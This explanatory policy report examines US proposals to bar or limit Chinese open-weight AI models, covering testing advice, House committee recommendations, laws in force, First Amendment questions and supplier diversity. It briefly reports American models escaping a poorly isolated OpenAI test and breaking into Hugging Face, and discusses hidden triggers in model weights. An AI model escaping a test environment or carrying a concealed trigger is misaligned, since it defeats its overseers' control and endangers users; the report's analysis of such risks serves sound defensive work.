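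The next step is to limit what the model can do by blocking outside connections and having a person approve an agent's riskier actions. These limits are more useful than any test of the model because they work against both known and unknown faults.

CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks are not enough. A company can compare the model's answers to the same task with and without the company's name, country and customers, in every language its staff use. Booz Allen warns against trying each prompt only once, as many buyers do, because the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and bad code the next.

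The number of repetitions matters a great deal. Suppose that a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in vulnerable code from p₁ to p₂, using the usual 5% test. It needs roughly this many answers to each version of the prompt:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a difference as large as the one between CrowdStrike's rates of 19% and 27.2% takes about 410 answers per group, or 820 in total. A company can generate these on its own server for little money, but someone then has to judge them. Seeing no difference after ten prompts is almost no evidence that the rates are the same.

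Code needs its own security checks, whichever model wrote it. Booz Allen found that standard scanning tools missed many flaws that appeared only when testers attacked the running software. A company should run the same kind of test on any software that handles passwords, payments or personal data. It should also have a second model ready and try switching to it once to find out how long the change takes.

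None of these checks can rule out a trigger that nobody thought to try. Customers of hosted American models cannot rule one out either, and they usually cannot examine the weights. For Airbnb's call summaries, the remaining doubt is probably acceptable, because the worst likely result is a bad summary. An electricity company that wants a model to write software for its substations has much more to lose. It should have people review and attack that software before using it, even if the model has passed every test.

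## Proposed rules for foreign open-weight models

In November 2026 the chairmen of two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and from federal contract work. If this were adopted, an electricity company could lose the right to use a Chinese model for those functions even after testing it thoroughly. That summer some officials had wanted much broader limits, and hundreds of technology companies had lobbied against a ban.

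### The letters of July 2026

The Commerce Department considered blocking access to Chinese developers' models in 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter* (2026). The issue came up again when Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. On 22 July, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said that Moonshot might have used a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). The US government could not stop a Chinese company from publishing its own weights, so any American limit would mainly restrict American users.

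Many of those users objected. The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration* reports that startups sent a letter, dated 22 July, to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Lutnick and other officials through the newly formed Little Tech Association. They warned that a ban on Chinese open models would cripple the next generation of American startups, and asked for targeted safeguards instead. They also distinguished between services that foreign companies operate and weights that a company hosts domestically.

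This distinction is useful because it is based on where data goes. A rule that used it could stop employees from typing customer records into DeepSeek's own app while still allowing Airbnb to run its copy of Qwen. But the rule would not address insecure code or hidden triggers, which come with the weights wherever they run.

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* followed two days later. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft organised this joint statement. Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and Meta were among the first to sign, and by early August it had 235 signatories, including Amazon and the Linux Foundation. They argue that open weights increase competition, keep customers from being locked into one provider and let them control their own data. In the copy that Microsoft (2026) posted in August, they add that America will win by spreading AI through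 factories, hospitals, farms and small businesses.

Most of these companies would also profit from the policy they recommend. Nvidia sells processors to anyone who runs a model, regardless of who trained it. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Amazon already offers Chinese models on Bedrock. Their financial interest doesn't make their arguments wrong, but it makes the statement weak evidence that Chinese weights are safe.

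Some senators shared the Peterson Institute's concern about unpredictable American controls. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), they told the administration that its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" to frontier models was giving companies more reason to adopt Chinese open weights.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic wanted

OpenAI earns its money mainly from closed models, but it signed the joint statement asking Washington to leave open weights available. MLex's *US technology companies defend open-source AI models* (2026) lists OpenAI and Google among the signatories on 24 July, whereas Willison describes OpenAI as a later signer. Forlini asked in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) whether such support was genuine. OpenAI has also published open weights, and a general ban on Chinese ones could become a precedent for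 limiting OpenAI's.

Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 27 July that the company opposed a blanket ban, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026). So the two laboratories disagreed less than the list of signatories suggests.

Anthropic has concentrated on making its models harder to copy. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the defences the company announced in October. Customers can no longer edit the record of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning, a two-stage system checks for bulk extraction, and suspicious accounts get smaller quotas, extra charges or a ban. Anthropic said that these measures had cut the reasoning text that copiers could extract by 90% to 99%, and that the detection system raised false alarms in fewer than 0.1% of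 its judgments on legitimate use. If that rate applies to single requests, a million legitimate requests could still trigger up to 1,000 false alarms.

These defences have an advantage over a ban because they target the alleged copying without restricting the delivery company that uses the resulting model. David Sacks suggested they might reduce the need for the government to intervene. But they are only as effective as those of the least protected provider, so Anthropic asked its competitors and the cloud companies to adopt similar ones.

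In November Amodei proposed legislation for frontier laboratories that would require outside testing and let the government block risky training. Such a law could bind Anthropic and OpenAI, but it could not stop Moonshot from training a model in China. If American open-weight models were advanced enough to be covered, the law could affect their developers more than closed ones, because a closed developer can add safeguards after release, while an open-weight developer such as Amazon would have to satisfy the testers before publishing the weights.

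### The House committees' recommendations

The committees published their report on 20 November. The House Select Committee on China announced it in *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) and, in the headline, accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. The report contains 12 recommendations in five groups: building an American alternative, finding out which models are running, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, penalising illicit distillation, and setting lasting rules with allies. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) and Bot Mutiny describe the main measures.

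| Measure | Intended benefit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| American open-weight initiative | A domestic model that companies would choose anyway | Somebody has to pay for a model that users download free |
| Provenance standard | A common way to record where a model came from | Distillation leaves few traces in the weights |
| AI bill of materials | Buyers learn which models a product contains | It depends on sellers being honest |
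| Bar on federal systems and contract work, with a narrow waiver | Chinese models stay out of government work | Deciding how much of a contractor's business it covers |
| Bar on high-risk functions in critical infrastructure | A flawed model cannot damage power or water supplies | Deciding which functions are high-risk |
| Systematic evaluation of Chinese models | Buyers get reliable warnings | No test can rule out a hidden trigger |

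A bill of materials lists what a product is made from. For an AI product, it might name the base model, its version and digital fingerprint, and whoever trained it further. If Anysphere had supplied one with Composer 2, buyers would have known about Kimi K2.5 without waiting for an outside developer to discover it. Large companies can already do most of this, since DoorDash gave the committees a count of its Chinese model families. The list is also useful for American models, because a company needs it to find every product affected by a flaw in any model.

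An inspector could catch some sellers who lie about a model's origin. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so an inspector who has both models' weights can compare them and see that one came from the other. The comparison would not detect a model trained from scratch on another model's answers, because its weights would be entirely different.

The two bars are more contentious. In July the chairmen acknowledged that companies had practical reasons for using Chinese models, and wanted "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications" and better American alternatives. The November measures mostly fit that approach. A bar on using these models to control a substation could be reasonable even without proof of sabotage, because an insecure program could leave a city without power and the utility has other models to choose from, but a bar on using them to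 summarise the utility's customer calls would protect very little.

Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, supports the committees' case on economic grounds. He told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security to save money upfront. This is probably too sweeping, since a company whose software leaks data pays for some of the damage. But its customers bear the rest, which is a good reason to require security checks. It is a weaker reason to base a rule on the developer's nationality, because American models write insecure code too.

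Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators concentrate on the terms on which developers release models and neglect how organisations deploy them. The models that broke into Hugging Face were American, and they escaped from a test that OpenAI had not isolated properly. Moonshot warns in its release notes that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions when instructions are ambiguous, and recommends setting explicit limits. A rule requiring isolation and human approval for agents that control infrastructure would cover both the American models and Kimi K3.

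### How far a bar reaches

A bar on "federal contract work" could stop a contractor from using a Chinese model on the government's project, or it could exclude any contractor that uses one anywhere. Section 889 of the 2019 defence act stopped agencies from buying Huawei and ZTE equipment and from contracting with companies that used it as an essential part of any system, even for work unrelated to the contract. If Congress applied the same contracting rule to Chinese models, a delivery company that wanted one federal contract might have to replace Qwen throughout its business.

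Deciding when an altered model no longer counts as Chinese is also difficult. Section 1651, proposed in the Senate's 2027 defence bill, would require the Department of War to bar models from ten named companies, including DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. Zhou explains that it would also cover models substantially derived from a barred model by fine-tuning, distillation, merging or quantization (rounding a model's weights more coarsely to make it smaller).

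Under that definition, Composer 2 would clearly be a derivative. So would Singapore's national model based on Qwen, although an allied government controls it. Distillation makes other cases much harder to classify. Nvidia trained its 2025 Llama Nemotron models partly on answers from DeepSeek-R1. They are American models built on American weights, but a strict official could decide that they derive substantially from DeepSeek.

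Security is one reason to include distilled models, since CrowdStrike found much the same flaws in a version of Llama trained on R1's answers. But developers use other models' answers for many purposes, such as teaching arithmetic, so the word "substantially" would need a threshold. Testing how a model behaves would be more informative than tracing which models it was derived from.

The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would extend a ban to the whole federal government. Agencies would have to remove covered AI applications and could not buy software that relies on them. The bill has limited exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Zhou expects such proposals to discourage government contractors from using Chinese models even before the proposals become law. This is plausible because a contractor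 gains little by building on a model it may have to remove a year later.

### What had become law by December 2026

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 defence act, section 6604 | Law since December 2025 | DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' national security systems |
| Homeland Security order 2026-01 | In force | DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies |
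| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defence bill | Apparently still a proposal | Ten Chinese developers' models in the Department of War |
| China FIREWALL Act | Apparently still a proposal | Models from "foreign entities of concern" across the federal government |
| The House committees' bars | Recommendations | Federal work and high-risk infrastructure functions |

Only the rules in the first two rows are binding, and both concern DeepSeek. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists exceptions for national security purposes and research. No federal law prevents an ordinary American company from using Chinese weights. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that the Homeland Security order does not apply to private businesses or individuals.

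Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security issued the order under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they have, along with third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order is dated 24 July, the same day as the companies' joint statement, but the public notice appeared only on 20 October. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception, a period that ended four weeks before the notice if counted from 24 July.

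Most of the order's evidence concerns DeepSeek's own service, which has servers in China, collects users' personal details, and has an iPhone app with serious flaws. The department's only claim about the weights is that the models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities. Yet the order also covers third-party products, which may run DeepSeek's weights on an American server and send nothing to China. The phrase "developed using" might even cover ordinary software that a programmer wrote with DeepSeek's help. A precautionary rule may be acceptable for government systems, but the department has not made a comparable case for banning private use.

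Other governments have also focused on the hosted service. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. In February, South Korean ministries blocked access to DeepSeek on their computers. Neither measure stops a hospital in Seoul or Milan from running downloaded weights on an offline computer.

### Free speech and a general ban

The First Amendment protects Americans' right to receive information from abroad as well as their right to publish their own. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it. The case concerned a copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine.

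No court appears to have decided whether model weights count as speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Researchers publish and study weights for similar reasons. The government could reply that nobody can read billions of numbers as text, and that a model is closer to a machine than to a book. But models produce text that people read, so courts would probably apply some First Amendment scrutiny to a ban.

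The government's best precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it barred from the United States. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and asked whether the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening much more speech than necessary. It upheld the law because the app collected data on about 170 million American users.

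That reasoning fits DeepSeek's hosted service well, but a model on an isolated American server collects no data for China. To justify banning such a model, the government would have to cite the risk of hidden triggers and insecure code, and a judge might ask why it had not required security tests instead. The committees also worry about the priorities and assumptions that Chinese developers build into their models. This may be a problem for readers, but it is the weakest legal ground for a ban because the government would be restricting a model for the views in its answers.

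A general ban on Chinese weights would probably need a new act of Congress. The Commerce Department could try the emergency economic powers it used in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. But antivirus software receives constant updates from its maker and can read every file on a computer, while downloaded weights do neither. Those powers also exclude informational materials, and federal judges relied on that exclusion in 2020 to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

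The narrower proposals carry much less legal risk. The government can generally choose what software it buys, although its defeat in Anthropic's California case shows that it cannot use purchasing to punish criticism. Barring certain models from controlling a power station regulates the operator's conduct and leaves everyone free to publish, download and study the weights.

### American models as a substitute

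Good American open-weight models would reduce the use of Chinese ones without a ban. The committees found that the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the comparison they consulted, behind six Chinese models. The Office of Senator Cotton has called Chinese models a "good enough" option for customers who want savings and flexibility, and it wants customers abroad to build on American models. A bill that Congress advanced in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

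The supply of American open-weight models improved quickly in the autumn. Reflection AI, an American startup, published its first, Beam, in early October. Beam has 501 billion weights but uses only 23 billion at a time, which lowers the cost of each answer. Amazon followed on 1 December with Ergo, which scored only slightly below Kimi K3.1 Pro on the public test of professional work.

Nvidia and Amazon have commercial reasons to support these free releases. Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, and every company that runs Beam on its own machines needs processors. Amazon can earn money by hosting Ergo. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. An American subsidy might therefore matter less than whether free weights remain good business for Amazon and Nvidia.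 If they do not, American users of open weights could be left with an ageing model too.

A foreign buyer who switches from Kimi to Ergo will still depend on another country for the next version, this time on American companies and law.

### Two suppliers and a tested backup

Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations in countries without a frontier developer to use two suppliers from different countries and to keep a tested open-weight backup. The US memorandum NSPM-11 also favours diverse AI suppliers for the government. For an American agency, two American companies may be diverse enough, because the main danger is that one goes bankrupt or falls out with the agency. A European customer of the same two companies could lose access to both through a single US government order.

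A hypothetical example shows how much the second country matters. Suppose that in a given year each supplier has a 2% chance of failing for its own reasons, and that each supplier's government has a 1% chance of cutting off foreign customers. If both suppliers are in the same country, the chance of losing both is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02² ≈ 1.04%

If they are in different countries and the risks are independent, it is

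(1 − 0.99 × 0.98)² ≈ 0.09%

Moving the second supplier abroad makes losing both suppliers about 12 times less likely. This estimate overstates the benefit if both governments react to the same crisis, or if both suppliers rent machines from the same cloud company.

Few countries offer a suitable second supplier. A European hospital could combine an American hosted model with Mistral's and accept somewhat lower quality. It could also use a Chinese hosted service, but that would send patients' data to China. The open-weight backup covers the remaining risk, provided that staff have already run it. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that this backup is both more capable and more politically exposed than people assume. Chinese weights are the obvious example of this exposure, since a government could tell its hospitals to remove them just as an American service became unavailable.

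### If China restricts future releases

*The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) predicted on 1 October that China's most powerful models would probably not stay freely downloadable. The House committees also report that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. China could do so under existing law by adding model weights to its list of technologies that need an export licence, as it did with recommendation algorithms in 2020 while Washington was pressing for a sale of TikTok.

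Developers have also begun to hold things back themselves, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 and Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro's hacking data. Alibaba published most of its Qwen3 models in 2025 but offered the largest, Qwen3-Max, only as a hosted product. If developers stop releasing their best models, they may still publish good small ones and charge for access to the best.

Five weeks after Fedasiuk's prediction, however, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model at the time. The committees' own report also cites an instruction from China's State Council to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", a goal that gives the government a reason to keep allowing releases. Gradual restrictions on the most capable models therefore seem more likely than a sudden end to all releases.

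Existing copies would keep working under such a restriction, so companies would mainly lose upgrades. Without a successor, K3.1 Pro would go from about three months behind the best hosted models to about nine months behind by June 2027. That would hardly matter for Airbnb's call summaries. It would affect Cursor much sooner, because its customers constantly compare coding models, and Cursor would have to repeat its training on an American or French base model.

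CNAS (2026) argues that widespread use of Chinese models gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage even if Beijing takes no action. The Party does have leverage over future versions, and this would become a more serious problem if American and European developers stopped competing. Because Ergo, Beam and Large 4 are available, a Chinese threat to withhold the next Kimi would inconvenience most companies but seriously disrupt very few.

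A Chinese restriction that kept Z.ai from publishing the weights of its next GLM model would also keep them from criminals, who would ignore an American ban. Governments worried about ordinary criminals may therefore gain more by persuading Chinese developers to test their most dangerous models and delay their release than by forbidding American companies to use the harmless ones.

### A delivery company, a firm under attack and a hospital

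The proposals would affect three hypothetical organisations very differently. The first is an American delivery company that uses Qwen on rented American servers for customer support. The second is an American company that uses GLM-5.3 on its own machines to investigate a break-in. The third is a European hospital that runs a small Qwen model in its own building to summarise records.

| Proposal | Delivery company | Firm under attack | European hospital |
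|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on foreign-run services only | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Bill of materials | Has to list the models in its systems | Helps it find affected products | Could learn what is inside American software it buys |
| Bar on federal contract work | Matters if it wants federal contracts | Could stop it working on an agency's logs | No direct effect |
| Bar on high-risk infrastructure functions | No effect | Matters if it runs a power or water network | No direct effect |
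| General US ban | Has to replace every Chinese model | Loses its fallback | Loses American sources of the weights |
| Better American open models | May switch voluntarily | Gains another fallback | Gains another fallback |
| Two suppliers and a tested backup | Useful, but an outage costs mainly money | Essential before an attack | Essential for urgent work |
| End of Chinese releases | Can wait for a replacement | Falls behind attackers over time | Keeps its model, but needs a new source |

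The delivery company would lose the most money under a general ban, though a transition period longer than DoorDash's six-month estimate would remove much of the cost. Security would improve only slightly, because the model answers questions about late dinners and the data already stays in the United States. For this company, a bill of materials and ordinary security tests seem enough.

An exemption that takes weeks to obtain is nearly useless to a firm under attack. A pipeline operator would also have to decide whether reading its own logs counts as a high-risk function, while it has little time for legal advice. Congress could solve both problems by exempting incident response on isolated machines in advance. The model poses limited danger there because it cannot send data out and investigators can check its conclusions against the logs. A client's contract might still forbid Chinese models,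 which is another reason to keep Ergo or Large 4 ready.

American purchasing rules do not bind the hospital, and European rules on privacy and medical devices apply to it whichever country its model came from. But a general American ban could still affect it indirectly. Hugging Face, an American company, would probably have to remove the Chinese files, and American cloud companies would have to stop hosting them. The hospital could get the weights from a Chinese site or a European copy, but it would need to check that nobody had tampered with them. It can store the files and their checksums now at almost no cost, and its staff can practise using them on an ordinary working day.
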